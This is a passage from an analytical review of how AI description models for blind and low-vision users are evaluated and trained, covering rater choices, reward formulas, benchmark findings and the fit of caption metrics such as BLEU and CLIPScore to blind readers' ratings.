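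One participant suggested checking objects by touch as well as comparing the models' descriptions. When the models disagreed about whether a medicine bottle was square or rounded, he said he could have felt its shape and would then have distrusted any model that got it wrong. *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025) suggests that Be My AI users could also ask for several descriptions of the same image, or forward the app's reply to a human assistant.

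### Errors in recent assistants

In their GPT-4o diary study, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues found nothing false in 92% of the opening one-sentence descriptions, but 35% of the replies to follow-up questions about text and graphics were at least partly false. The mistakes included wrong cooking times and addresses, which are hard to notice. When the text was unreadable, the model still tended to give a confident-sounding answer.

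Participants nevertheless gave a trust rating of 1 or 2 out of 5 in only 26 of 446 completed entries. They usually gave these low ratings after acting on the answer or asking someone. One participant asked whether some cheese had blue mould on it. The app found none, but a friend nearby could see it. Another participant gradually stopped cross-checking after a run of accurate replies. Users may check even less as models improve, which would make a thumbs-up weaker evidence that a particular answer was right.

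Newer models still make up details in situations that a blind user may not recognise. *VIABench* (2026), a benchmark built from blind people's videos, tests models on questions that conflict with the scene. Someone might ask for the expiry date on the milk while holding up a carton of juice, and a made-up date would sound fine to them. Open models such as InternVL-3.5 and Qwen2.5-VL invented details in such cases, while closed models generally did much better.

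Checking also takes blind people longer. In *Lost in Instructions* (2026), AI-rewritten product instructions mentioned parts that did not exist, including an AM/PM slider, and blind participants went looking for them. *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026) describes a similar problem with software. A sighted user can often see at once that a button isn't there, but a blind user has to go through the interface with a screen reader to make sure. An app that asks for a rating as soon as it has replied collects the label before the user has begun this search.

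*Beyond Alternative Text* (2026) argues for considering helpfulness, correctness and ease of checking separately. Blind people are well placed to judge how easy a description is to check. For example, "The power button is the round one with a raised dot" gives the user something to feel for, while "the green button" does not.

### What an error costs

A sighted rater may find an error and still misjudge how much it matters to a blind user. One participant interviewed by MacLeod and colleagues preferred less information if it was reliable, because a mistaken retweet could embarrass her in front of friends. Another still wanted more information after learning how wrong the captions had been, and said he could decide for himself what to trust. Alharbi and colleagues cite an earlier study in which blind people accepted low-risk navigation errors but not a mislabelled toilet door.

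The medicine example shows how these costs should affect hedging. Let $p$ be the chance that the model is right and $c$ the number of points that a wrong definite answer costs. A definite answer is better than a hedged one if

$$2p - c(1-p) > p, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

With the original penalty of 2 points for a wrong answer, the model should be at least 67% sure before it gives a definite answer. If the penalty for a wrong dose is 20 points, the model should be at least 95% sure. If the question is about the colour of socks the user will only wear at home, and the penalty is half a point, 33% is enough.

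Sighted people with the photos can measure how often the model is right. They are much less able to estimate the harm a mistake would do, which depends on what the user plans to do and whether anything else would catch the mistake. A pharmacist may know more than the user about the danger of a double dose, but not whether the user was about to take one. If raters count a wrong dose and a wrong sock colour as one error each, a model trained on their labels will learn to state both with equal confidence.

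## Training models on sighted labels guided by blind users' criteria

Sighted people can check a description against the image, but they need to know which mistakes and omissions matter to a blind listener. Researchers can try to tell them by turning what BLV people want into criteria that sighted people or AI models can apply. Three projects from 2025 and 2026 did this: Sightation for science diagrams, VL-Guide for walking directions and PAVE for questions about first-person videos.

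None of them trained a model on ratings by BLV people. Eight BLV teachers checked Sightation's results, and eight BLV people rated early descriptions for VL-Guide. The paper on PAVE reports no ratings by BLV people.

### Sighted people as judges of diagram descriptions

In *Sightation Counts*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) started with about 5,000 grade-school science diagrams of things like food webs and the Earth's orbit. Describing a diagram well takes skill and time, so they had AI models write the descriptions and sighted people judge them.

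GPT-4o mini and Qwen2-VL-72B each described every diagram twice, once from the diagram alone and once with a "guide" as well, a set of questions and answers about the diagram that a model had written beforehand. Kang and colleagues hoped the guide would help the models pick out the important parts. In their example, a description of the Earth's tilt was 180 words long without the guide and 113 with it.

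They then divided the criteria according to what each group could judge:

| Group | What they judged |
| --- | --- |
| 30 sighted annotators, with the diagram | Factuality, informativeness, succinctness and diversity; the better of two descriptions; the best sentence in each |
| Sighted teachers at schools for the blind, with the diagram | The same four qualities, the better description, and usefulness to BLV people |
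| BLV teachers, from the text alone | Succinctness and diversity; usefulness as a summary, for multiple-choice questions and for open-ended questions; how interpretive the text was |

("Diversity" here means that a description explains the diagram from several angles.)

Only the 30 annotators' judgments went into the training data. Their instructions mentioned that the project was for visually impaired people, but also that this pilot would measure how well models assist sighted users. The annotators, who could see the diagram, had to choose the better description "in your opinion" and rate how well each text helped them become informed, so they were judging by their own preferences. The BLV perspective entered only through the choice of qualities, which Kang and colleagues based on earlier research, and through the guide.

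### How 1,000 diagrams became 16,000 pairs

The annotators worked on about 1,000 diagrams, each with four descriptions, and usually three people judged each diagram. Kang and colleagues made preference pairs from their answers in three ways:

- **2,000 direct choices.** Annotators compared the two GPT-4o mini descriptions with each other, and did the same for the two from Qwen.
- **4,000 pairs from ratings.** For each GPT-4o mini description paired with a Qwen one, the description with the higher average rating became the chosen text.
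- **10,000 pairs from deleted sentences.** The rejected text was a description without the sentence that an annotator had called the best. The chosen text was the same description without some other sentence, picked at random, so that the two had similar lengths.

People therefore compared the texts directly in only one pair out of eight. Factual errors also carry little weight in the pairs derived from ratings. Suppose one description scores 3 for factuality and 5 for the other three qualities, while its competitor scores 5 for factuality and 4 for the rest. The less accurate description wins, with an average of 4.5 against 4.25.

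The deleted-sentence pairs make up most of the data and mainly teach the model to include the kind of sentence sighted annotators liked best. These sentences mostly came from the beginning or end of a description. Deleting an opening sentence can leave a text that starts abruptly, so some pairs may teach the model little more than to begin with an introduction.

Annotators also seem to have agreed on the best sentence barely more often than they would by chance. Three annotators for each of 4,000 descriptions would give 12,000 pairs, and removing repeats left 10,000, or about 2.5 different "best" sentences per description. The descriptions average 188 words and most of the chosen sentences have 20 to 30, so a typical description has seven or eight sentences. Three people picking at random from seven sentences would choose about 2.6 different ones. This estimate uses rounded counts and assumes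 that a repeat means two annotators chose the same sentence.

Such disagreement can produce contradictory pairs. If one annotator picks the sentence about the Sun and another picks the one about the seasons, one pair can train the model to keep the Sun and drop the seasons while another can train it to do the reverse.

According to the paper's main text, sighted annotators chose these sentences, but an appendix refers to BLV annotators who listened to the descriptions. The main text is probably right, because only the sighted annotators' instructions include this task.

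### What training changed, according to BLV teachers

Kang and colleagues trained two smaller Qwen2-VL models, with about 2 billion (2B) and 7 billion (7B) parameters. They first trained each model to imitate 4,000 descriptions of other diagrams, then trained it with DPO on the 16,000 pairs. During DPO, they adjusted all of the 2B model's weights but only a small set of added weights in the 7B model.

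Eight BLV teachers and a group of sighted teachers then rated descriptions from these models and others. The paper's text mentions nine sighted teachers, but its table of participants lists ten. The paper reports changes in the BLV teachers' ratings as effect sizes, meaning the difference between two averages divided by the pooled standard deviation. By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

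| Quality | 2B, training | 2B, training plus guide | 7B, training | 7B, training plus guide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Succinctness | 0.06 | −0.09 | 0.37 | 1.69 |
| Diversity | 0.87 | 0.90 | −0.06 | 0.46 |
| Useful as a summary | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Useful for multiple-choice questions | 0.29 | −0.18 | −0.54 | 0.20 |
| Useful for open-ended questions | 1.01 | 0.76 | −0.74 | 0.00 |
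| Average | 0.49 | 0.36 | −0.17 | 0.58 |

Training seems to have helped the 2B model and slightly hurt the 7B model, whose descriptions became less useful for answering questions. When both the trained and untrained versions used the guide, training improved the 2B model by 0.52 on average and the 7B model by only 0.01.

The paper's introduction claims a much larger gain, an average of 1.67 standard deviations in usefulness for the 2B model. The tables don't support this, since the 2B model's three usefulness scores average 0.50 for training alone and 0.32 for training plus the guide. The closest number to 1.67 is the 7B model's 1.69 for succinctness.

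Even the smaller gains are doubtful. When the 2B model didn't use the guide, the BLV teachers gave it lower raw ratings after it was trained on all five qualities. Its diversity rating, for example, fell from 3.18 to 2.03 out of 5, yet the effect-size table shows an improvement of 0.87. Kang and colleagues warn that raw ratings are comparable only within a pair of versions that went to the same teachers, and the trained and untrained models belonged to different pairs. A stricter teacher may have rated the trained model, but dividing by a standard deviation does not correct for strictness, so it is unclear how lower ratings turned into a gain.

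Each number also came from very few people. Each BLV teacher got 40 diagrams with two descriptions each, and almost all of the BLV averages are consistent with exactly 40 ratings. This suggests that each comparison rests on one teacher. If so, the measured effect of training partly reflects the difference between two teachers.

### Where BLV and sighted teachers disagreed

It is safer to compare two versions that the same teachers rated. The next table shows the average of the BLV teachers' three usefulness ratings beside the sighted teachers' estimates of usefulness to BLV people. The last column gives the average score from an AI judge, QVQ-72B, for factuality, informativeness, succinctness and diversity.

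| Versions compared | BLV teachers | Sighted teachers' estimate | AI judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini, without and with the guide | 3.01, **3.25** | 3.35, **3.40** | **4.08**, 4.03 |
| Untrained 2B, without and with the guide | **3.28**, 3.24 | 3.93, **3.98** | 3.31, **3.51** |
| Trained 2B, without and with the guide | 2.68, **3.39** | 4.34, **4.50** | 3.33, **3.52** |
| Untrained 7B, without and with the guide | 4.12, **4.18** | **4.37**, 3.97 | **3.95**, 3.65 |
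| Trained 7B, without and with the guide | **4.03**, 3.96 | **4.03**, 3.95 | **3.95**, 3.64 |
| Untrained 72B, and trained 7B with the guide | 3.78, **4.43** | **3.35**, 2.98 | **4.10**, 3.65 |
| Untrained 7B, and trained 2B with the guide | 4.20, **4.35** | **4.65**, 4.28 | **3.92**, 3.55 |

The sighted teachers favoured the same version as the BLV teachers in only three of the seven comparisons. The sighted teachers had between 6.5 and 33 years of teaching experience, worked at schools for the blind, and were explicitly asked to judge on behalf of BLV people, so they should be as able as any sighted person to make this kind of judgment. Several of the gaps are tiny, though, and could easily reverse with another teacher.

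BLV and sighted teachers disagreed most clearly when comparing the 72B model with the much smaller trained 7B model. BLV teachers found the 7B model's descriptions more useful and rated them much higher for succinctness (4.55, against 3.60). Sighted teachers found them less useful and less informative but almost equally factual, so they probably objected to what the shorter descriptions left out.

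Both groups could be right. BLV teachers know what it is like to listen to about 190 words on a diagram, which takes over a minute at an ordinary speaking rate. But they couldn't tell that a description had skipped half of the food web, and they had to guess whether it would help with exam questions about a diagram they couldn't see. Sighted teachers could spot what was missing, but might have overestimated how much of it a student needs.

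This comparison doesn't show that the preference training worked, either. The 7B model might have beaten the 72B model without preference training, since BLV teachers' ratings of the 7B model hardly changed with it.

### From fear to hazards and distances

Kim and colleagues involved BLV people earlier in the process. For VL-Guide, their project on walking directions, they asked BLV participants to rate AI-written descriptions and then wrote criteria for sighted annotators. The main text mentions six participants, but the participant table lists six people in the first round and two returning and two new people in the second, for a total of eight. Seven of the eight were men, seven were at least 48, and none listed a guide dog among their main navigation aids.

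The participants rated how afraid a description would leave them, whether they could act on it, whether it contained enough detail, whether it was concise, and how good it was overall. Kim and colleagues kept the last three for the sighted annotators but replaced the first two with things that people can check in a photo:

| What BLV participants judged | What sighted annotators judged instead |
| --- | --- |
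| Fear | Whether the suggested actions are safe; whether the text invents, repeats or misorders anything |
| Ability to act on the description | How many directions are wrong; how many distances are wrong |

This gave seven dimensions. A participant might say that "the shop is nearby on your left" leaves them unsure how to get there, while an annotator would check whether there really is a shop ten steps away at 10 o'clock.

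Replacing fear makes some sense, because a blind person may stay calm when a description misses an approaching car, whereas the annotator can see the car. But the substitute covers only part of what the participants reported. Directions can be safe and accurate and still leave someone too unsure of themselves to set off, perhaps because there are six turns to remember. An annotator looking at a photo has little way of knowing this.

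The scoring scale also doesn't fully reflect how serious an error is, although Kim and colleagues write that a single spatial error can pose a critical risk. A response gets 5 for direction if every direction is right, 4 if one is wrong and 3 if two are wrong. A response that says "Turn left into the road" would therefore still get 4 if its other directions were right.

Kim and colleagues followed other wishes more closely. They capped the safety score at 4 for any response with one of the generic warnings that participants disliked. They also turned the wish for an overview before the details into a template with a scene description, the main obstacles and then numbered steps. Participants strongly preferred this template in the second round.

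Some rules didn't come from the participants. The prompt that Kim and colleagues used before the first round already described colour as "useless information" for BLV users. That is a poor assumption for people with low vision, who may find a shop by its red sign, and blind people often ask about colour too. GPT-4o mini also generated most of the requests, such as entering a named shop, and 24 sighted people removed those they thought a BLV person wouldn't make. BLV participants later checked the quality of the requests.

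### A scorer trained mainly on other labels

Twenty-five sighted annotators scored about 2,100 responses on the seven dimensions, with two or three people per response. Kim and colleagues used these scores for testing, not for training VL-Guide's automatic scorer. GPT-4o mini scored the roughly 1,570 examples in the project's training set, using similar criteria.

They trained the scorer in two stages. In the first, they took a model that reads images and text and added a component that outputs a single number. They adjusted the model to make its number $r_i$ as close as possible to a human score $h_i$:

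$$\min \sum_i (r_i - h_i)^2.$$

These scores came from existing general-purpose datasets in which people had rated image captions and AI-generated pictures, so the model learned broadly which texts people think match an image well.

In the second stage, Kim and colleagues froze that model. For each image, request and response, they took the list of numbers $z_i$ that the model computes internally just before giving its score. They then fitted a simple linear formula, $\hat{y}_i = Wz_i + b$, to predict all of the separate scores at once:

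$$\min_{W,b} \sum_i \lVert y_i - \hat{y}_i \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert W \rVert^2.$$

Here $y_i$ holds the scores for direction, distance, safety and so on, and the last term keeps the weights small so that the formula doesn't fit quirks of the data. Scoring a response with this formula is much faster than asking a large model to write out a judgment. A developer can also see whether a response scored badly for direction or for length.

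BLV people influenced this scorer through the wording of the criteria and the template for the responses, but their ratings didn't determine any weights. GPT-4o mini wrote requests, edited the other models' responses and scored the edited responses for training. It was a questionable choice for scoring directions, because Kim and colleagues found that models of this generation, including GPT-4o mini, had trouble giving precise directions and distances. They sometimes confused the user's viewpoint with positions in the image, and called something "8 o'clock" that was at 10 o'clock for the user.

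An early, smaller version of the scorer agreed only weakly with the BLV participants' own ratings, with a Kendall's tau of 0.10. Tau is the share of pairs that two sets of scores put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders, so the scorer and the participants agreed on about 55% of pairs if there are no ties. Training on 11,200 pairs of unstructured and structured responses had barely changed tau. The main tests of the larger scorer used Sightation and VL-Guide's test set, where the labels come largely from sighted people.

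### Rewriting the reference answers

Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) took the criteria in *PAVE* from VL-Guide: accurate directions, accurate distances, safe and actionable advice, no invented content, enough detail, and conciseness. They applied these to EgoBlind, a collection of blind people's videos and questions. EgoBlind's questions came from real use, unlike VL-Guide's requests, but its existing answers were often unhelpful.

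GPT-4o mini scored every answer from 0 to 100 using frames from the video, and answers that scored at least 85 were kept. Gemini 3.6 Flash rewrote the others in up to two rounds, without seeing GPT-4o mini's scores or reasons. If a question still had no acceptable answer, a model wrote a new one from scratch, which had to pass the same test. Four reviewers then checked the results against the videos, though Li and colleagues don't describe any of them as BLV.

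| Question | Original answer | Rewritten answer, shortened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How do I open this suitcase? | Just open it. | Find the zip along the side seam and undo it all the way round. |
| Where is the cashier counter? | The store doesn't seem to have one. | No counter is visible in the view. |
| Is it clear to cross the street now? | Yes. | No, a three-wheeled vehicle is moving on your right and a car is parked ahead. |

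The new answer about the suitcase is more useful. The new answer about the counter is more careful, since there could be a counter outside the frame. The new answer about the street reverses the original, so one of the two is wrong, and a person who followed the wrong one could get hurt. Someone who can see the video has to determine which is correct, whatever wording BLV people prefer.

The new dataset has 4,762 questions, 549 fewer than EgoBlind. Li and colleagues dropped questions for which no answer reached 85 points. This could have removed some of the hardest questions, where a cautious or partial answer was the best available.

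### A reward that puts correctness first

Li and colleagues first trained three open models to imitate the rewritten answers. They then used reinforcement learning, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. It compared each new answer with the accepted ones and gave a correctness score $C$ of 0 or 1. It also gave a quality score $S$ from 0 to 5, based on the six criteria. The reward is

$$R = 2C + \frac{S}{5}.$$

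A wrong answer scores at most 1 and a correct answer scores at least 2, so a wrong answer always scores lower than a correct one for the same question, however polished it is.

In one of the paper's examples, a user needs to open a door, and some models made up a button. "Pull the door handle" was correct but got only 3 for quality because it didn't explain where the handle was. PAVE's answer placed the handle to the user's right and told them to pull it towards them, which got 5. If the invented button got 2 for quality, a made-up figure, the rewards would be:

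| Answer | $C$ | $S$ | $R$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Press a button that doesn't exist | 0 | 2 | 0.4 |
| "Pull the door handle" | 1 | 3 | 2.6 |
| Pull the handle on your right towards you | 1 | 5 | 3.0 |

The model writes eight answers to each question, and training makes the better ones more probable. Each answer is scored by how far its reward is above or below the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all eight answers mention the handle, and four have a reward of 2.6 and four have a reward of 3.0. The average is 2.8 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so the better answers get +1 and the others get −1.

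If four answers are right and four are wrong, all with the same quality score, the right answers again get +1 and the wrong ones −1. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives a difference in wording on one question as much influence as a difference in correctness on another, so correctness comes first only among answers to the same question.

Li and colleagues drop a group of eight answers if all are wrong, or if all are correct and their quality scores differ by less than 2. A model that misses the same hazard in all eight answers therefore gets no training on that hazard at this stage.

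The reward also ignores how much harm a wrong answer could do, and it can favour guessing. Suppose the accepted answer gives the strength on a medicine label that the model can barely read, and the judge scores a correct reading 4 for quality, a wrong reading 0, and an honest "I can't read it" 3. The refusal doesn't match the accepted answer, so its reward is 0.6. A guess with probability $p$ of being right has an average reward of $2.8p$, which is higher than the refusal's once $p$ is above about 21%. These quality scores are invented, but a user who might take the wrong dose would want a guess to be far more likely to be right than that. The problem is smaller when the accepted answer says the label is unreadable, because a refusal can then count as correct.

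### What the "BLV Score" measures

The paper reports a "BLV Score" for each model, which is the average of the $S$ scores GPT-4o mini gave its answers to 1,091 test questions. GPT-4o mini's scores therefore determined which reference answers were good enough, supplied the training reward and measured the final results. A higher BLV Score means that a model's answers better meet the six criteria as GPT-4o mini applies them, but BLV people might disagree with its ratings.

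Training raised the accuracy of InternVL2.5-8B, the best of the three models, from 54% to 67% and its BLV Score from 2.91 to 3.29. Most of this gain came before the last stage, reinforcement learning, which raised accuracy from 66.1% to 67.0% (about ten more correct answers) and the BLV Score from 3.19 to 3.29. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, reinforcement learning added about four correct answers and left the BLV Score practically unchanged.

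Training on the rewritten answers instead of the originals raised InternVL's accuracy by seven points. The test answers had been rewritten in the same way, which favours a model trained on that style, so the gain is weaker evidence for rewriting than it looks. In a fairer test, BLV people would compare answers from both models without knowing which model wrote which.

In one of the paper's success stories, a user asks whether the way to an escalator is clear while a person is standing directly in front of them. Most of the other models missed the person. PAVE answered "No." and GPT-4o mini gave it 5 out of 5 for quality. The answer was correct and may have prevented a collision, but it didn't tell the user what was in the way or whether to wait or walk around it. VL-Guide's participants wanted descriptions to include both obstacles and concrete directions.

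After training, InternVL's answers averaged 6.4 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 10.4 for the same model trained with an older prompt. Short answers suit someone who wants a yes or no, but BLV people in the survey by Huh and colleagues usually preferred an expert's long answer to a word or two, so shorter answers are not necessarily better.

The correctness score also has flaws. Li and colleagues note that some untrained models did well on questions about using objects because they listed several possible actions. An answer that mentioned both a button and a handle could count as correct, even though a blind person would have to search for a button that isn't there.

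### What survives each handover

Because PAVE borrowed VL-Guide's criteria, it is possible to follow the participants' wishes through both projects:

| What VL-Guide's participants wanted | What sighted annotators scored | What happened in PAVE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To feel less afraid | Safe actions and nothing invented | Two of the six criteria behind one quality score |
| To be able to act on the description | Correct directions and distances | Two more of the six criteria |
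| An overview first, then details | Responses that follow a fixed template | Usually a short direct answer |
| No generic warnings | At most 4 out of 5 for safety if there is one | Not one of the six criteria |
| Different amounts of detail for different people | The average of two or three opinions | One score from GPT-4o mini |

Criteria about facts in the scene were preserved best, because both annotators and models can check a stated direction against the image. Conciseness remained a criterion in name, but its meaning depended on who applied it. Disagreement among participants was lost first, since a model can't learn which user wants more detail from an average of two or three sighted people's opinions.

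Some of these losses were reasonable. PAVE answers specific questions, so it doesn't need VL-Guide's full template to report the shape of an incense brick. But each team relied on the previous step without checking the whole chain. Asking the original participants to rate a few dozen of PAVE's answers would have tested, with little effort, whether the criteria still meant what those participants had intended.

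### Keeping a real question or task

Proxy raters have an easier job when they know what the user wanted. In *Guiding Multimodal Large Language Models with Blind and Low Vision People Visual Questions for Proactive Visual Interpretations* (2025), researchers compared descriptions of 92 images, each paired with a real question from a blind or low-vision user. The models didn't see the question, but the researchers did, and they judged each description mainly by whether it answered the question. If a user had asked for the expiry date on a carton, a plain description that included the date would be preferred to a well-written one that left it out.

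This method captures more of the user's need than a general criterion like "sufficient". It still needs rules for cases where neither description answers the question. In those cases, the researchers favoured descriptions that explained problems with the photo, avoided overconfident mistakes and named things specifically. A BLV person might rank these priorities differently.

*SweeperBot* (2025), a system for exploring 3D models of products, instead gave BLV participants a task in which they compared four products at a time and decided which to buy. Sighted people separately rated the quality of the descriptions. A researcher checked participants' reasons for their choices against the 3D models. This check can reveal when a description led someone to choose the wrong product to buy, which a rating from 1 to 5 might not show.

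Larger groups of BLV raters are possible too. *VideoA11y* had 40 BLV people rate each video with existing human-written descriptions and with AI-written ones. The AI-written descriptions scored significantly higher on all four qualities, including accuracy. The accuracy ratings need some caution because participants had limited or no sight, but they were well able to judge the descriptions' clarity, which 28 of them specifically valued. PAVE could have used a similar test for its final answers.

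### AI models as stand-ins for blind raters

Researchers could also ask a language model to act as a blind rater, which would be much cheaper than recruiting people. This needs testing, because Sightation's AI judge preferred the same version as the sighted teachers in six of the seven comparisons above but agreed with the BLV teachers in only two.

This wasn't a fair test of a simulated blind rater, though, because the judge saw the diagram and was instructed to act as an experienced educator, with no mention of blind people or usefulness to them. A better simulation would hide the diagram, explain that the reader is listening to the text, and describe the reader's goal. Even then, the model might apply the popular advice to keep descriptions short when a particular BLV reader would have liked the extra detail.

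Researchers would need to test such a judge on BLV ratings that were not used to design it. As with sighted raters, the fair comparison is how well one BLV person predicts another's choices. If two BLV people agree on 70% of pairs and the judge agrees with each of them on 68%, it predicts their choices nearly as well as another BLV person would. At 55%, it would be only slightly better than chance. The test should report results for long descriptions, uncertain answers and low-vision users separately, because a decent average could hide consistent errors in any of these cases.

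For some purposes, a model can take the place of the reader instead of the rater. Sightation's diagrams come from a collection that includes about 15,000 multiple-choice questions. Researchers could give a model only the description, ask it those questions, and subtract the score it gets without the description, since it may be able to answer some questions from its training alone. The difference would measure how much useful information the description contains. This would help to settle whether the short descriptions that BLV teachers liked left out something students need, but not whether a longer description would be worth another minute of listening.

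## How automatic scores track blind and sighted ratings

Developers can't have people rate every description from every version of a model, so they rely on automatic scores for most comparisons. Researchers have compared several of these scores with ratings from sighted people and from blind and low-vision (BLV) people. Most tests on still images reuse the same 68 descriptions of Wikipedia pictures.

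### Counting shared words

Researchers most often score image captions with BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE-L, according to *Reference-Based Metrics Are Biased Against Blind and Low-Vision Users' Image Description Preferences* (Kapur and Kreiss, 2024). These reference-based metrics measure how many words a new description shares with descriptions that people wrote.

BLEU counts runs of consecutive words. Let $p_n$ be the share of the description's $n$-word runs that also occur in a reference, $c$ the length of the description and $r$ the length of the reference. Then

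$$\text{BLEU-}N = \min\left(1,\ e^{1-r/c}\right) \times (p_1 p_2 \cdots p_N)^{1/N}.$$

The first factor is the brevity penalty. Without it, the one-word description "can" would get a perfect BLEU-1 score against any reference containing that word.

ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both the description and the reference, allowing gaps. Its score combines the shares of the two texts that this series covers. METEOR matches single words, including synonyms and related forms such as "can" and "canned". It gives far more weight to covering the reference than to avoiding extra words, and lowers the score if the matching words are scattered.

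Suppose the only reference is "A can of pears on a counter". Four possible descriptions would get the scores below, with equal weights for ROUGE-L and the original weights for METEOR.

| Description | BLEU-2 | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A can of peaches on a counter | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| A can of pears | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| A can of pears in juice on a counter, best before June 2027 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
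| Canned pears in juice, best before June 2027 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

For the first description, six of the seven words and four of the six word pairs match, so BLEU-2 is $\sqrt{6/7 \times 4/6} = 0.76$. Every word and word pair in "A can of pears" matches, but it has only four words and the reference has seven, so the brevity penalty reduces its score to $e^{1-7/4} = 0.47$.

BLEU-2 and ROUGE-L therefore give their highest score to the description with the wrong fruit, because only one of its seven words, "peaches", is wrong. All three metrics give their lowest score to the last description, which someone choosing a dessert might well like best. Adding a second reference that began "Canned pears in juice" would raise its score a lot, so the scores depend heavily on who wrote the references and how many there are.

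### Six metrics and 68 descriptions

Kapur and Kreiss tested BLEU-1 to BLEU-4, METEOR and ROUGE-L on the Wikipedia descriptions that BLV and sighted people had rated in a study by Kreiss and colleagues. They scored each of the 68 descriptions against the other descriptions, usually about four, that people had written for the same image in the same article. All six metrics correlated more strongly with sighted ratings than with BLV ratings, and the correlations with sighted ratings were more often statistically significant.

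This doesn't show that the difference between the groups is significant, and the paper reports no test of it. Suppose a metric correlated at 0.35 with sighted ratings and 0.20 with BLV ratings (made-up figures), and the two groups' ratings correlated at 0.5. With 68 descriptions, the first correlation would be significant and the second would not. But if the true correlations were equal, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in five. The gap would have to be about 0.23 to be significant at the usual threshold. The gap is in the same direction for all six metrics, but this adds little evidence because they all count overlapping words in the same texts.

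Noise could also explain some of the gap. Each BLV average comes from four people. The 59 sighted participants gave about 3.7 ratings per description across the full set, but the researchers chose the 68 descriptions with the most ratings, so the sighted averages probably rest on more people. A metric will correlate better with a less noisy average even if it fits both groups' opinions equally well.

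Still, the gap could plausibly be real, because sighted crowd workers wrote all of the references, some of them very poor. A high score means that a description resembles what these workers tended to write, so an unusually thorough description can lose points for being better than its references. Kapur and Kreiss attribute the gap to how the metrics work, but their test can't separate the effect of the formulas from that of the references. Scoring the same descriptions against references written jointly by blind and sighted people would separate the two.

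### Length, context and the number of references

Kapur and Kreiss examined three possible causes. The first was length, since BLV raters had tended to prefer longer descriptions. None of the six metrics correlated significantly with length, so their scores don't reflect this preference.

But the effect is probably small. Length accounted for about 15% of the variation in BLV ratings. Suppose a metric is unrelated to length and tracks everything else in the BLV ratings as well as it tracks sighted ratings. Its correlation with BLV ratings would then be $\sqrt{1-0.15} = 0.92$ times its correlation with sighted ratings. A correlation of 0.40 with sighted ratings would become 0.37 with BLV ratings, and a larger gap would need another cause.

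To study context, Kapur and Kreiss pooled the references for each image across all of its articles, so that a description from the article on advertisements could have references from the article on hairstyles. Correlations with BLV ratings mostly fell and correlations with sighted ratings mostly rose, but the metrics behaved differently:

| Metric | Effect of pooling references across articles |
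| --- | --- |
| METEOR, ROUGE-L | Lower correlation with both groups' ratings |
| BLEU-1, BLEU-2 | Higher correlation with both |
| BLEU-3, BLEU-4 | Lower with BLV ratings but not with sighted ratings |

The fall for BLV ratings fits other evidence that BLV readers care about the article. It is harder to explain why irrelevant references would improve any metric. Pooling also gives each description roughly three times as many references, so it changes both their number and their relevance. The paper doesn't explain why the pooled test has 250 examples when BLV people rated only 68 descriptions.

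A separate analysis varied the number of references within one article from one to eight. More references raised the correlations for METEOR, ROUGE-L, BLEU-3 and BLEU-4, and lowered them for BLEU-1 and BLEU-2. The pattern was similar for both groups, so collecting more references of the same kind may improve a metric without closing the gap between the groups. Few descriptions had as many as eight references, so the results at the upper end are unreliable.

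### CLIPScore and the missing article

Reference-free metrics avoid the problem of who writes the references. The best known is CLIPScore, which uses CLIP, a model from OpenAI that turns images and texts into lists of numbers, or vectors. CLIP's training made the vectors of matching images and texts point in similar directions. With $\hat{\imath}$ and $\hat{d}$ for the image and description vectors, each scaled to length 1, the score is

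$$\max(\hat{\imath} \cdot \hat{d},\ 0),$$

which software usually multiplies by 2.5.

Kreiss and colleagues illustrate the main difficulty with a photo of a park that has a gazebo in the centre and a sculpture in the foreground. A careful description of the gazebo works well in an article on gazebos but badly in one on sculpture. Suppose readers would rate it 5 in the first article and 1 in the second. CLIPScore depends only on the photo and the text, which are the same in both cases, so it must give the same score. The best compromise would be 3, which is two points off each time. Replacing CLIP with a more capable model would not change this. Reference-based metrics can avoid this problem, because people can write different references for each article.

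When Kreiss and colleagues shuffled the descriptions so that most were paired with the wrong picture, the average CLIPScore dropped from 0.73 to 0.43, so the metric can detect gross mismatches. But it did not correlate significantly with either group's answers to any question about the 68 correctly matched descriptions.

The missing article can't be the whole explanation, because people rated each description only in the article it was written for, so no text in this test needed two different scores. More likely, nearly all the descriptions were accurate, and the good ones differed from the poor ones in which details they gave. CLIP is trained to match text with pictures, and a dull but accurate description can match very well.

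### SPURTS and the pull of length

SPURTS was designed to capture the style and fluency of a description. It runs the description through a language model and measures how much information passes through each part of the network. The score is the median across layers of the highest value in each layer. Because SPURTS uses only the text, it could not detect that a description had mistaken pears for peaches.

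SPURTS nevertheless correlated with BLV people's overall ratings, at 0.41 according to Kreiss and colleagues, and not significantly with sighted ratings. This is the reverse of what Kapur and Kreiss found for word-counting metrics, but it is not good evidence that SPURTS captures what BLV readers want. SPURTS scores also correlated with length, at 0.45. In the researchers' regressions, length alone explained 15.2% of the variation in BLV ratings, SPURTS alone explained 8%, and the two together explained 16.6%. Once length is known, SPURTS adds only 1.4 percentage points. (A correlation of 0.41 would correspond to about 17%, not 8%, so these figures don't quite fit together.)

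SPURTS also tended to give higher scores to descriptions that BLV raters thought contained more irrelevant information. A developer who chose models by SPURTS could end up with longer, more padded descriptions and believe the choice was justified because the metric correlates with BLV ratings.

### Adding the article to CLIPScore

Kreiss and colleagues then tried a version of CLIPScore that takes the article into account. With $c$ for the article's vector, $d$ for the description's vector, and hats for vectors scaled to length 1, they give the formula as

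$$\hat{d} \cdot c + d \cdot (\hat{\imath} - \hat{c}).$$

The first term is meant to reward a description for fitting the article, and the second is meant to reward it for conveying what the image adds to the article. The next table shows each correlation with human ratings before and after the change.

| Question | BLV raters | Sighted, before seeing the image | Sighted, after seeing it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
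| Overall quality | 0.08 → 0.20 | −0.01 → 0.24 | 0.14 → 0.33 |
| Imaginability | 0.10 → 0.18 | 0.06 → 0.32 | Not asked |
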